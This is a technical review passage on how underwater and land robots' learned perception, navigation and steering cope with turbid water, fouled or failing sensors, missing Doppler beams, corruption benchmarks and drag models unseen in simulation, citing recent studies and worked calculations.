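Real surveys differ in depth, seabed and lighting as well as turbidity. To study turbidity alone, Ismiroglou, Bengtson and colleagues (*Beyond Aesthetics*, 2026) attached rocks, litter and other objects to a LEGO baseplate at the bottom of a tank and added oat milk in steps to cloud the water. Four fixed cameras photographed 33 arrangements at 10 levels, from clear to nearly opaque, for 1,320 images in total. Because nothing moved within each arrangement, the team could outline the objects in the clear images and reuse the outlines for the murky ones.

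The team trained three segmentation models on 25 arrangements and tested them on the other eight. Accuracy fell as turbidity rose, even when the training images covered the same turbidity. Murky training images improved accuracy in murky water, but the murkiest ones could lower it in clear water. Models trained only on murky images sometimes did worse even in conditions that matched their training, so a robot that works in murky harbours still needs some training images taken in clear water.

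A runtime monitor for turbidity could score the quality of each picture, but two standard scores for underwater images, UIQM and UCIQE, were only weakly related to how well the models performed. When software lowered the contrast and left the edges sharp, the models still found most of the objects, although the standard scores were worse for these pictures than for truly murky ones. A monitor based on contrast would raise many false alarms on such pictures. The team's own score, PCD, measures how much edge structure survives and followed the models' accuracy most closely.

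PCD also depends on the scene, as its inventors acknowledge. Bare sand has few edges however clear the water is. On a related measure, almost all of SubPipe's images score close to zero, so a monitor with a fixed threshold might raise an alarm along most of the pipe. An operator would have to set the threshold using images of the same kind of seabed.

Some quality measures improve as the water gets cloudier. *Gaussian Splatting Underwater* (2026) tested software that builds a 3D model from photographs. The test compared views of the model with photographs the software had not used and scored the match in decibels, with higher scores for closer matches. From clear water to a turbidity of 7 NTU (a measure of how much light the particles scatter), the score rose from 32.0 to 35.9 decibels, but the average depth error grew from 99 to 848 millimetres. The software had reproduced the haze as if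 it were a solid surface, and haze is easy to match because it has so little detail.

### When people can't see the objects either

Ismiroglou and colleagues had reliable outlines because they could label the clear pictures first. On a real survey, people have to label murky ones. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen, August 2026) measures how well people do this.

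The study used five arrangements from the tank, each at low, medium and high turbidity. Each of 104 volunteers outlined the objects in three pictures and rated their confidence in each outline from 0 to 100%. They could zoom in and adjust brightness and contrast. The team collected 11 to 36 sets of outlines per picture and compared them with one another and with the reference outlines from clear water.

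Even in clear pictures, people disagreed about what to outline and how. Of the 79 who labelled one, 12 outlined the baseplate as an object, and one outlined only the largest rock. Some traced the hole in a mug's handle and others ignored it. Their outlines were mostly good, with a median IoU of 91.5% in clear water. At medium turbidity, several people split one rock into two or three objects because only its bright patches stood out. At high turbidity, people missed many objects, especially dark and distant ones. The best outline in each of the murkiest pictures still had an IoU between 89% and 97%, and it was nearly always of an object close to the camera.

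Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Its rank correlation with the IoU, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, was 0.26 at low and medium turbidity and −0.01 at high turbidity. People who saw the murkiest picture first were less accurate on it than those who had started with clearer pictures, yet their average confidence in their outlines was about 55%, against about 30% for the others. They probably did not know what they were missing.

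Agreement between volunteers worked better. Pixels that many of them had marked usually belonged to an object, and a pooled outline could match or beat the best individual outline. But pooling cannot recover an object that almost everyone missed.

Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which asked for "objects of interest" without defining them. The volunteers also weren't inspectors, and 58% had never annotated an image before. A trained team with a written rule for annotating pipes and anodes should agree more closely in clear water. It is less clear that training would help with objects obscured by haze.

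Missing labels can make a robot's test scores too low or too high. Suppose a murky survey contains 100 anodes and the labellers find 80. One detector finds 90, including 75 of the labelled ones. Its measured precision is 75/90, or 83%, although every detection is correct, and its measured recall is 75/80, or 94%, although its true recall is 90%. A second detector finds exactly the 80 that the labellers found, so it scores 100% on both measures despite missing a fifth of the anodes. The worse detector would score higher, and this could easily happen in practice because a detector trained on such labels learns to ignore faint objects.

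The pipeline datasets have this problem too. Marnet needed two contrast-enhanced versions of each SubPipe image to locate the pipe. MarinaPipe has two sets of labels, a fine one that marks only the visible parts of the pipe and a coarser one. The table above uses the coarse labels. With the fine ones, the same network's IoU on the training video is 0.093 instead of 0.335. Any accuracy reported for murky water therefore includes labelling error, which hardly anyone measures.

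Clearer pictures of the same place would help people label murky ones. For every high-turbidity picture in the tank study, the most accurate labeller had already seen less murky ones. An operator could film part of a pipe from close up or on a calm day, outline it in that footage and transfer the outlines to later, murkier footage, as long as the vehicle's position is known accurately enough to align the two.

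### Light and echoes around a ship's hull

In 2026 the Spanish company IQUA Robotics reported trials of its Sparus II, an AUV that swims back and forth under a vessel in port and photographs the hull. Its multibeam sonar sends out a fan of sound beams to measure the hull's shape, so that the vehicle can keep a constant distance from it. The trials covered four vessels, including fishing, research and defence ships, and produced 3D models with centimetre resolution, according to Marine Technology News' *IQUA Robotics Successful Proves Use of AUV for Autonomous Ship Hull Inspection*.

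The method worked on the uniform parts of the hull, but at the stern, sound bounced off the propellers and rudders and disturbed the automatic tracking. An echo that takes an indirect path arrives late, so the sonar can place a surface farther away than it is. On the sides of the ship, the bright water surface was also in the picture, and the hull came out too dark. A camera that sets its exposure by average brightness would produce this effect, and a detector trained on evenly lit plates could then miss rust that a longer exposure would have shown.

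The company plans to add lamps, more cameras and a 3D sonar. It has not published error rates for the stern or the sides, and its account doesn't mention a learned component in the tracking. The trials suggest that an operational design domain could usefully list the parts of the hull as well as the state of the water. If the vehicle fails under the hull, an automatic escape manoeuvre takes it to open water.

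### When sonar helps

Sound travels well through murky water, so sonar can find a pipe that no camera would show. The review *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) explains that lower frequencies reach farther but show less detail. Sonar suits tasks such as following a pipe or avoiding an obstacle, but it can't replace a camera for inspecting surface rust because it doesn't record colour.

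Learned sonar detectors also struggle in unfamiliar conditions. Álvarez-Tuñón and colleagues trained one to find the SubPipe pipeline in side-scan sonar images, which show the seabed on both sides of the vehicle. On images from the same survey, its average precision was 98.1%, averaged over IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%. On 7,900 images from another survey of the same site, it was 14.9%. A smaller version of the detector fell from 96.3% to about 10%. The pipe and the type of sonar were the same in both surveys, but the sand looked different, and the pipe's size and shadow in the images had changed, partly because the vehicle was at a different height.

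Geometry explains the shadow. A pipe blocks the sound and leaves a dark strip behind it, as an object does in front of a lamp. If the pipe's top is h above the sand, the vehicle's height is H and the pipe is a distance R to the side, similar triangles give a shadow of about

h · R / (H − h).

A pipe that rises 0.5 metres above the sand, 10 metres to the side of the vehicle, casts a 2-metre shadow when the vehicle is 3 metres up but only a 0.9-metre shadow when it is 6 metres up. A detector that has learned to recognise pipes by their long shadows may miss the pipe from the greater height.

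This failure would have been fairly easy to anticipate because the vehicle records its height. Software could compare that height with the range in the training data and raise an alarm before anyone relies on the detector. The sand is harder to check because no instrument on the vehicle measures its texture.

Aubard and colleagues found very little research on such failures: four papers on detecting OOD sonar inputs, four on adversarial attacks (small changes designed to mislead a model), two on uncertainty and none that proved mathematically how a sonar network behaves within given noise limits. Gains were sometimes small. One framework retrained a detector on deliberately disturbed images and improved its robustness by at most 1.85%. The disturbance imitated a real incident in which wind and waves lifted the sonar out of the water, black lines appeared across the images, and the detector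 missed a wall.

Since the review, *RSOD* (2026) has added 3,929 images in ten categories, taken by a forward-looking sonar on an ROV. They include 1,231 images of steel frames but only 81 of divers, so a detector could easily do worst on divers, whom a vehicle most needs to avoid. Within REMARO, OceanScan-MST is turning its sonar perception into a product, according to CORDIS.

Combining camera and sonar is another option, since murky water and stray echoes don't always occur together. *Active Mapping of Underwater Litter Using Camera-Sonar Fusion* (2026) describes a vehicle that searches the seabed with both, but all of its experiments were simulated. The segmentation networks did so well on the simulated images that the researchers had to artificially lower the networks' confidence to imitate real water.

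## Fouled and failing sensors on underwater and land robots

Dirt on a robot's lens, unlike cloudy water, stays with the robot when it moves to another site. Its sensors can also stop without warning or slowly lose accuracy. These faults may give the learned components inputs unlike their training data, even if the structure and the water are as expected.

### A fault tree for an underwater mission

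Engineers at Aalborg University in Denmark work on vehicles that inspect offshore structures and clean marine growth off them. In *Fault Tree Analysis of Sensor Technologies for Autonomous UUV Navigation*, Sørensen, von Benzon and colleagues (2022) traced how sensor faults could stop such a mission. A fault tree starts with one unwanted event, in this case the vehicle being unable to finish the job without a pilot's help, and branches down to its possible causes. Any one of the causes below an OR gate is enough to trigger the event above it, while all the causes below an AND gate must occur together.

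The tree covers nine sensors: a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a magnetometer, a pressure sensor, an echo sounder, a sonar, a camera, an acoustic positioning system and a Doppler velocity log (DVL), which measures speed by bouncing sound off the seabed. Near a structure, navigation fails only if two systems both fail. One tracks features of the structure with the camera or sonar, and the other adds up the vehicle's own movements. Collision avoidance depends only on the camera, sonar and echo sounder. The team gives it higher priority than navigation because a collision can damage the vehicle.

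The other critical measurement is attitude, the vehicle's orientation, which is needed to work out a position from four of the nine sensors. A DVL, for example, measures speed along the vehicle's own axes, and software uses the heading to convert this into movement north or east. A heading error of 5 degrees puts the calculated position 8.7 metres to one side after 100 metres of travel.

This shared dependence makes a backup less useful than it looks. Suppose each of the two navigation systems fails on 10% of missions. If they fail independently, both fail on 1% of missions. But if a bad attitude reading disables both on 5% of missions, and their other failures are independent, both fail on about 5.3%. These numbers are illustrative, because Sørensen and colleagues had no failure rates and left them to future work.

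### The test in the Port of Esbjerg

Because so few sensors can prevent a collision, Sørensen and colleagues compared two of them, a stereo camera and an imaging sonar, at about 0.2, 0.6 and 1 metre from a harbour wall in Esbjerg. At 0.2 metres both gave good measurements. From farther away the wall's texture was unclear in the camera image, but the sonar still measured the distance. The researchers conclude that a vehicle with only a camera would not detect an obstacle until it was 0.2 to 0.6 metres away. At half a metre per second, that leaves 0.4 to 1.2 seconds to stop.

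The harbour water was naturally turbid, and the vehicle was not cleaning during the test. The cleaning tool and the growth it loosens can cloud the water further, but the team illustrated this with a separate photograph and did not measure it. The test also covered only one wall, and the camera results are images from one of the two lenses, not the distances stereo software would calculate.

Neither the fault tree nor the test included a learned component. A learned obstacle detector would have received the same unclear pictures.

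### Sudden loss, slow fouling and drift

Sudden loss of sensor data is the easiest fault to detect, because a simple timer can raise an alarm when data stop arriving, but reacting in time is harder. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) tested a robot arm whose learned policy plans its movements in short chunks. When each chunk had a 10% chance of losing all camera images, the arm made abrupt jumps and succeeded in 2 of 30 trials, compared with 14 of 30 when the cameras worked.

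Slow fouling gives no such signal. For *Design of magnetic coupling-based anti-biofouling mechanism for underwater optical sensors* (2022), Ramirez, Stefanini and colleagues grew pond algae in clear acrylic dishes and photographed a white card through them. They converted each picture to pure black and white and calculated its mean squared error against a picture from day 0. After 16 days without cleaning, the error was 0.0864, which means 8.6% of the pixels had changed, since each pixel was either 0 or 1. The team had added a growth stimulant, and the rate at sea would differ.

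Suppose that the algae had spread steadily, by 0.54 percentage points a day. A monitor that compares each picture with one from an hour earlier would find a difference of about 0.02%, far less than a passing fish would cause. It would find the same 0.02% on day 16 as on day 1, because the reference picture gets dirtier along with the new one. With a fouling rate r and a reference picture of age L, the difference is always

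r · L,

however long the fouling has gone on. A monitor that keeps the picture from day 0 finds a difference of r · t after t days. With a threshold of 2%, it would raise an alarm after 3.7 days.

A fixed reference only works for a view that should not change, because otherwise a new structure would also set off the alarm. An operator could photograph a printed target before each dive, or use a part of the vehicle that is always in view. Regularly recalibrating a monitor's threshold on recent images would bring back the original problem, because fouled images would then count as normal.

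Sensor drift may not affect the camera images. A gyroscope's error builds up over time, or a pressure sensor's depth reading shifts with temperature. Each reading looks plausible on its own, so only a comparison with another sensor reveals the error. In open water, a magnetometer can correct a gyroscope's heading, but steel structures distort the magnetic field, so the magnetometer is least reliable near the steel being inspected.

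### Growth on the lens or on the structure

A fouled lens is a particular problem for a robot that measures marine growth. *Marine-Fouling Composition Estimation using Cost-effective Sensing* (Mai, Sørensen and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned component of the Aalborg group's inspection software, a network trained on synthetic images. The network labels each pixel as hard growth, soft growth, structure or background, and the share of growth pixels gives the coverage. A sonar about 20 cm from the surface estimates the thickness from the width of the echo. On a mooring post in a Danish harbour, soft growth decreased with depth, as biologists would expect, but the team has not yet compared the results with an expert's assessment.

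If algae grow on the camera's window, the network could label them as soft growth on the post. The measured coverage would then rise a little from one dive to the next, as it would with real growth. Mai and colleagues don't report testing this, but they mention a similar weakness in the sonar measurement, which counts anything between the sonar and the structure as growth, including floating debris.

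Movement between frames can separate the two. If a camera with a focal length of f pixels moves sideways by a distance d, a point at distance z shifts in the picture by

f · d / z.

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 2 cm sideways at 20 cm from the post shifts the growth on the post by 100 pixels in the image. Algae on the window stay in the same place in the image because the window moves with the camera. Software can therefore find the algae by averaging many frames from a moving vehicle, which blurs the structure but leaves the algae visible. The method doesn't work while the vehicle hovers in one place, and it also picks out scratches and any part of the vehicle in view.

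A thin, even film has no pattern to find. It only lowers the contrast, much as cloudy water does. Changing the distance helps here, since haze in the water clears as the vehicle approaches the structure and haze on the window does not. A sonar measurement or a wiper can provide further evidence:

| Check | Growth on the lens | Growth on the structure | Cloudy water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move sideways | stays at the same pixels | moves with the structure | no fixed pattern |
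| Move closer | looks the same | looks larger and sharper | haze clears |
| Measure with sonar | echo from a bare surface | thicker echo | little change |
| Wipe the lens | disappears | remains | haze remains |

The Aalborg sonar can resolve 2 mm at best, so the sonar check would miss a thin layer of algae on the structure, and the software could wrongly attribute the algae to the lens.

### Covered cameras and dusty lidar

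Researchers seem to have published no trial in 2025 or 2026 with real dirt, droplets or oil on a robot's lens. The nearest equivalent is *CAP* (2026), which tested a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1, with its camera partly or fully covered. The robot completed 20 of 20 trials with a clear camera, 19 of 20 with a partial cover and 5 of 20 with a full cover. All five successes with a full cover were on stairs, and the robot failed every such trial on a platform or a gap, where it needed to see the edge in advance.

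The result of 19 out of 20 is encouraging, but the researchers designed this policy to cope with poor images, and an ordinary policy might do worse. A cover also differs from a droplet, which bends light and can distort the image without hiding anything.

*AVD* (2026) tested the lidar of a remotely operated wheelchair in 2,025 scans. The average lidar yield was 95.9% of the clear-air level in mist, 92.6% in real dust and 76.6% with the sensor's opening obstructed. The targets and distances also varied between conditions, so these differences may not be entirely due to the dust or the obstruction.

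A lidar that loses few returns may still miss an obstacle. The wheelchair test showed that something nearby was reflecting the laser, but not that it was the target. Dust also reflects light, and in *Autoware in Construction* (2026), dense dust near a vehicle on a building site produced the strongest echoes and dominated the scan. Some lidars can be set to report the last echo of each pulse instead, which may come from a solid object behind the dust. The project also filters out weak reflections above the ground, because dust usually reflects weakly. This filter could also remove a dark obstacle, which would be more dangerous than a false alarm.

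### Missing Doppler beams

A DVL sends four beams of sound to the seabed, and the change in pitch of each echo gives the vehicle's speed along that beam. The software has to find three unknowns: the forward speed u, the sideways speed v and the vertical speed w. Suppose that the beams point forward, backward, left and right, each tilted 30 degrees from the vertical. (The usual arrangement is turned by 45 degrees, but the argument is the same.) The forward and backward beams then measure

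y₁ = u · sin 30° + w · cos 30°

y₂ = −u · sin 30° + w · cos 30°.

Subtracting the second from the first gives u, and adding them gives w. Neither contains v. If the left and right beams are missing, a vehicle drifting sideways at 0.2 metres per second gets the same readings as one that isn't drifting, so after a minute its position estimate is wrong by 12 metres.

Sahoo and Klein (2026) explain in *DVL-DeepONet* that fewer than three beams do not determine a unique velocity. An estimator then also needs other measurements or assumptions about how the vehicle usually moves, which a network can learn from past missions. Yona and Klein (2023), in *MissBeamNet*, trained a network to predict the missing beams from the remaining ones, the previous six measurements, the depth and the earlier velocity. With two beams missing, its average speed error was 0.062 metres per second, a little under 30%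 lower than the 0.087 from averaging recent readings.

*NAViLoss* (2026) compared several estimators on 13 trajectories of the same vehicle, Snapir, in the Mediterranean. The researchers trained the networks on nine trajectories and tested them on two others, removing two beams in software:

| Estimator | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|
| ELC, a formula without learning | 1.991 |
| MissBeamNet | 0.329 |
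| DVL-DeepONet | 0.254 |
| The new network | 0.175 |

Snapir covered about 10 km in these trajectories. Its average speed was roughly 1.9 metres per second, so the best error is about 9% of that speed. When the researchers repeated the test with different trajectories held back, the new network's average error was 0.235. MissBeamNet's error is about five times the figure Yona and Klein reported, but the increase can't be attributed to distribution shift alone because the recordings, the amount of training data and the error measure all differ.

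Testing on new trajectories is better than testing on the training data, but these tests used the same vehicle in the same sea. The *NAViLoss* researchers say they have not tested other vehicles, seabeds or acoustic conditions. *LiBeamsNet* (2022) came a little closer to testing outside the training conditions by training on data from one sea trial and testing on data from another date and sea state. Its speed error reached 7.2% when one particular pair of beams was missing.

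In real use, beams go missing over a deep trench, for example, or when the vehicle tilts sharply. Before simulating beam loss, Yona and Klein removed all invalid readings from their data, including some from times when beams really were missing, because those readings have no correct answer to compare with. They therefore tested the networks mostly on easier stretches of seabed, and the networks' errors during a real loss may be larger.

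Some estimators replace the DVL completely. *Transformer-Based Robust Underwater Inertial Navigation in Prolonged Doppler Velocity Log Outages* (2025) bridged outages of up to 50 seconds on two unseen missions. In the longest outage, it reduced velocity error by up to 63% compared with using the motion sensors alone.

In *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization*, Zhou, Gezer and colleagues (2026) estimate the vehicle's speed from motion sensors, depth, thruster commands and the electrical supply. On three new missions, the position error was lower on average than with a DVL. The benefit was greatest when the ocean current was fairly strong. This is surprising because the networks receive no measurement of the current, and three missions are too few to show that this pattern would hold elsewhere. The team recommends replacing a DVL removed after training with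 a dummy of the same shape and underwater weight, because otherwise the vehicle would move differently than it did in the training data.

An operator can check such an estimator while the DVL still works by having software hide two beams at regular intervals and compare the network's predicted velocity with the four-beam measurement. This would reveal an unfamiliar current or a change in the vehicle before the estimator is needed, although it can't reproduce the trench or sharp tilt that causes a real loss of beams.

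### Synthetic corruption benchmarks

Engineers can also test a vision model before deployment by corrupting its test images in software. One widely used set has 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severity levels: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) applied this set to 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. The published results use only severity level 3.

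The benchmark's main measure is a model's lowest score across all the corruptions. If a model has an IoU of 0.60 under each of 14 corruptions and 0.20 under snow, its score is 0.20, while its average is 0.57. A worst-case score is useful for safety, but it should exclude snow when the robot works inside a tank.

Models that were more accurate on clean images were usually more accurate on corrupted ones too, though even the best lost a lot of accuracy. Models based on transformers, a newer type of network, generally did better than older designs, and model size mattered less. Some corruptions in a second set, which includes more realistic motion blur and fog, made the detectors fail almost completely.

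The researchers also checked whether performance on synthetic corruptions predicts performance in real bad conditions. They tested segmentation models, trained on clear street scenes, on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. The models' average scores on the 15 corruptions correlated strongly with their scores on these photographs. The researchers conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for collecting such images.

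That conclusion is too strong for inspection robots. A strong correlation helps an engineer choose the better of two models, but it doesn't establish how accurate that model will be on a real structure. Synthetic fog on its own correlated only weakly with the real photographs. Those photographs also show bad weather on roads, not mud, oil or algae on a lens.

Of the 15 corruptions, frost comes closest to fouling because it imitates ice crystals on a lens or window. The best clue to a dirty lens is a pattern that stays in the same place from frame to frame, but the benchmark can't show this because it tests single images. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test kit for robots that build maps from video, adds dark, blurred spots and keeps them fixed across frames. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds dirt, water blur, soiling patterns and scratches to driving images, with the dirt and water blur at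 three severities. An engineer could apply these severities in sequence to imitate a lens that slowly gets dirtier.

Real conditions also combine several kinds of degradation. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) tested an underwater detector under increasingly strong combinations. At the strongest level, its mAP was 4% of the clean score, and recall fell from 51% to 2%. A detector in this state draws hardly any boxes, so its report on a damaged structure would look like a report on a sound one.

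### Wipers, agreement checks and fallback sensors

Cleaning is the simplest remedy for a dirty lens. Ramirez and colleagues built a window wiper that is moved by a magnet inside the housing, so the motor stays dry. One pass took 8 seconds and used 0.84 watts. After 16 days of growth, a single pass restored the picture almost to its original quality. Daily passes would use less than 1 watt-hour a year, so scratching is a bigger concern than energy. The wiper left slight scratches on the window, which could build up into a permanent fixed pattern.

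Software could start the wiper when image quality drops, but the tank study of turbidity found that standard quality scores are a poor trigger. A low score also doesn't show whether the lens is dirty or the water is cloudy. Comparing images from before and after a wipe would show which, as long as the vehicle stays still.

Comparing sensors is a more general check. If a camera and a sonar give different distances to a wall, at least one is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. A third sensor can identify the faulty one if its errors have a different cause. Three sensors that rely on the same faulty attitude reading may agree and still be wrong.

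Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, combined several checks of a ground robot's lidar in a tunnel filled with dense smoke. Radar is less affected by smoke than lidar but gives less detail. Their runtime monitor calculates 12 features of the lidar data, including the number and density of points and the gap between the lidar's and the radar's estimates of the robot's position. A network trained on runs in clear air reconstructs these features, and a large reconstruction error triggers a switch to radar. The clear-air reference stays fixed, so the monitor can detect a gradual decline. A separate timer switches to radar if no scan has arrived for 1.5 seconds, because the network can only assess scans it receives.

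In one smoke run, the monitor switched from lidar to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data stopped arriving. The lidar position estimate was off by kilometres, while the combined system stayed close to the radar's estimate. In clear air, the robot kept using lidar. When the researchers removed the monitor's direct measure of the gap between lidar and radar, the switch in the smoke run came only 0.3 seconds later. Removing the number and density of points delayed it by 47 seconds.

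The tunnel had no independent record of the robot's position, so nobody can say how accurate the radar was or whether the switch came too early. The alarm threshold is the 99th percentile of errors on the training runs, not on a separate calibration set, so it doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor averages its score over the latest 50 scans, which take 10 seconds. That is acceptable when a sensor degrades gradually, but the vehicle at the Esbjerg wall would have had about a second to react.

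A robot without a suitable second sensor can still change how it moves. After trials with legged robots at a lunar test site, *Toward Lunar Legged Robots* (2026) recommends that robots detect dust or degraded optics and then move more cautiously. An underwater vehicle with a failing camera could slow down, or back away from the structure until a pilot takes over.

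## Water forces the controller was not trained on

A vehicle can slow down or back away from a structure only if it responds to its thrusters as the controller requires. A learned steering policy is usually trained in a simulator, so its commands suit the simulated vehicle and water. If real water pushes harder or from another direction, the vehicle may miss its waypoints or hit the structure even though every sensor works.

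### Drag, added mass, buoyancy and current

Along one direction of travel, a simple model of the motion is

(m + mₐ) · dv/dt = T + B − d₁ · u − d₂ · |u| · u, with u = v − c.

Here v is the vehicle's speed over the seabed and c is the speed of the current, so u is the vehicle's speed through the water. T is the thrust, m is the mass, and B is the net force of weight and buoyancy in that direction.

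The d₁ and d₂ terms are drag. *Comparison of Dynamic and Kinematic Model Driven Extended Kalman Filters* (2021), a study of underwater navigation, also splits drag into a linear and a quadratic part. The quadratic part dominates at higher speeds because it quadruples when u doubles, while the linear part only doubles.

A current changes the drag on a vehicle even if its speed over the seabed stays the same. A vehicle surveying at 0.5 metres per second over the seabed, against a current of 0.5 metres per second, moves through the water at 1 metre per second, so the quadratic drag is four times what it would be in still water. On the way back it drifts with the water and has no drag, although the DVL gives the same speed on both legs.

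The term mₐ is the added mass. When a vehicle accelerates, it also accelerates some of the water around it, so it responds as if it were heavier. For a sphere, the added mass is half the mass of the water it displaces. A 26 kg spherical vehicle that neither floats nor sinks would respond to its thrusters as if its mass were 39 kg.

Buoyancy can also turn the vehicle. Weight acts at the centre of mass and buoyancy at the centre of the displaced volume, and designers usually put the centre of buoyancy higher so that the vehicle rights itself. If it is 1 cm higher on a 25.9 kg vehicle and a technician fixes a 0.907 kg instrument 30 cm behind the centre, the centre of mass moves back by 1 cm. Ignoring the instrument's own buoyancy, the vehicle would then hang tail-down at about 45 degrees with its thrusters off.

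Much smaller offsets matter too. In *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (2025), a real vehicle commanded to pitch by 34 degrees always stopped slightly off the target angle, although it rolled by the same amount without error. The researchers attribute the pitch error to their simulator, which assumed the two centres were perfectly aligned.

These quantities are difficult to measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Dynamics For Underwater Vehicle-Manipulator Robots* (2026) reports that the walls of the test pool and the flow from the thrusters both affected the sideways forces. Values measured in a pool may therefore be wrong in open water or beside a ship's hull.

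### Training a steering policy

In *Learning to Swim*, Cai, Chang and Girdhar (2024) trained a policy for an AUV with six thrusters. The policy is a small neural network. At each step it receives 17 numbers describing the vehicle's distance from its target, its actual and desired orientation, and its velocities, and outputs a command for each thruster. The reward for position is exp(−e²), where e is the distance to the target in metres, so it is 1 at the target, 0.37 at 1 metre and 0.02 at 2 metres. Other terms reward the right orientation and low thrust.

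The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the policy more likely to repeat commands that led to more reward than expected. It limits the size of each change so that a few lucky attempts don't distort the policy. Training took 10 to 20 minutes with 2,048 simulated vehicles running at once.

Cai and colleagues also tried domain randomization, which varies the simulated vehicle's properties during training so that the policy tolerates variation. They randomized the volume and centre of buoyancy, then tested three policies in simulation on a vehicle with 1.5 litres less volume and a centre of buoyancy 20 cm too far forward. Randomization reduced the mean squared error in orientation from 0.401 to 0.195 and the position error from 0.108 to 0.081. When they doubled the range, the orientation error was 0.204 and the position error was 0.104, almost as high as without randomization.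 They suggest that a policy trained on very different vehicles learns an average behaviour that is too cautious for any one of them.

They then ran the policy with the smaller range on a real vehicle in a tank. The vehicle returned to its position after a person dragged it away with a stick, but it settled slightly off target, especially in pitch and sideways position. This is typical of a controller that reacts only to the present error. If it pushes upwards with 10 N for every metre the vehicle is too deep, an unexpected weight of 2 N will hold the vehicle 20 cm too deep. A conventional PID controller avoids this with a term that grows for as long as the error lasts. *Knowledge-Distilled End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Smooth 6-DOF Thrust Control* (2026) notes that adding a similar term to a learned policy reduced the lasting error in simulation but left overshoot and oscillation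 in a constant current.

### Three drag models in CORL-AUV

Randomization varies the properties that engineers choose to vary, and the rest of the simulator stays as it is. In July 2026, Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, tested how much the rest matters. They trained policies for a 25.9 kg AUV with three different models of drag:

- The equivalent box replaces the vehicle with a solid box that has the same mass and moments of inertia, and calculates the drag on the box. It needs no experiments, but it ignores the vehicle's real shape.
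- The fitted model comes from the real vehicle. The team drove it up to speed, cut the thrusters and recorded how it slowed down, in 60 straight runs and 29 usable rotations. The model assumes that drag is proportional to speed.
- The fluid-based model comes from computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates the flow of water around a detailed 3D model of the vehicle. One case takes about 100 seconds, far too slow for training, so the team trained two neural networks to imitate about 273,000 results. The networks are 700,000 times faster.

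The box and the fitted model treat each axis separately, so the drag along an axis depends only on the speed along that axis. The fluid-based model includes interactions between axes, such as a sideways force caused by forward motion. As a simplification, it uses one network for straight motion and another for rotation, and the software adds their outputs, because covering every combination of the two would have taken decades of computing.

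The team compared all three with 9,125 new CFD cases in which the vehicle moved and rotated at once:

| Drag model | Force error, root mean square (N) | Mean force error (N) | Root mean square error at lower speeds (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid-based | 15.03 | 8.28 | 8.36 |
| Equivalent box | 29.33 | 18.47 | 16.46 |
| Fitted to the vehicle | 41.22 | 27.19 | 21.30 |

This comparison favours the fluid-based model because the reference is also a fluid simulation, not real water. It also disadvantages the fitted model, which was based on data from fairly slow runs. Below about 0.43 metres per second, the fitted model was more accurate than the box.

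### Tank and sea trials

The more important test was how the policies steered the real vehicle in a tank. The vehicle had to visit the corners of a square with 1.7-metre sides, arriving within 20 cm of each corner and 25 degrees of the right orientation. Roche and colleagues repeated the test with three sets of reward weights, because a policy's success can depend on how its designers balance accuracy against thrust. The policies trained on the fluid-based model completed the most waypoints overall, and their results varied least between the sets. The policies trained on the box were very sensitive to the choice of weights.

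The sea trials took place in a calm part of Lameshur Bay in the US Virgin Islands. The robot swam three 4-metre segments five times with each policy. The policy trained on the fluid-based model had a 19% lower median tracking error than the one trained on the box, took 11% less time and used 31% less control effort, a measure based on the squares of the thruster commands. A small current ran almost parallel to two sides of the pattern and may have biased the measurements.

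### The extra 0.907 kg

Roche and colleagues then added 0.907 kg, or 3.5% of the vehicle's mass, to the stern. They trained a new policy on each drag model, using the reward weights that had worked best for that model. During training they varied the volume by 2% either way and the offset between the centres of mass and buoyancy by up to 2 cm. They had calculated that these ranges would be enough to cover the added weight.

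| Drag model used in training | Effect of randomization on reward in simulation | Waypoints reached by the real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid-based | little change | 15 of 15 |
| Fitted to the vehicle | little change | 0 of 15 |
| Equivalent box | lost nearly half | 0 of 15 |

The policy trained on the fluid-based model completed all five runs, though it was slower and used more thrust than without the weight. The simulator correctly predicted that the policy trained on the box model would have trouble. It also predicted that the policy trained on the fitted model would succeed, but the real vehicle didn't reach a single waypoint with that policy. An operator who used the simulator as an acceptance test would have approved it.

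The difference is too large to be bad luck in individual runs. But the team trained only one policy per drag model for this test, and different reinforcement learning runs can produce quite different policies, so five more runs of the same policy provide little evidence about the method. The randomization may also have been too narrow. Two per cent of the volume is about 0.52 litres, which changes the buoyancy by the equivalent of 0.52 kg. A steel weight of 0.907 kg would pull the vehicle down by the equivalent of about 0.79 kg, which is outside that range. If so, the successful policy handled a condition outside its training, while the other two may have failed partly because of the weight.

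### Why randomization can't correct the form of drag

Randomizing the vehicle's volume adds an upward or downward force that doesn't depend on speed. Moving the centre of buoyancy adds a turning moment that depends on orientation. Neither can reproduce a missing force that grows with speed, so every simulated vehicle has the same error in its drag.

Randomizing the drag coefficients would help if their values were wrong, but it would not correct a wrong formula. For example, the quadratic drag on a sphere acts directly against its motion with a force of k · s² at speed s. If the sphere moves diagonally, halfway between forward and sideways, its speed along each axis is 0.71s and the true drag along each axis is 0.71 · k · s². A model that treats the axes separately gives k · (0.71s)², or 0.5 · k · s², which is 29% too low. No single value of k is right for both diagonal and straight motion,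 because increasing k by 41% to correct the diagonal drag would make the drag 41% too high when the sphere moves straight ahead.

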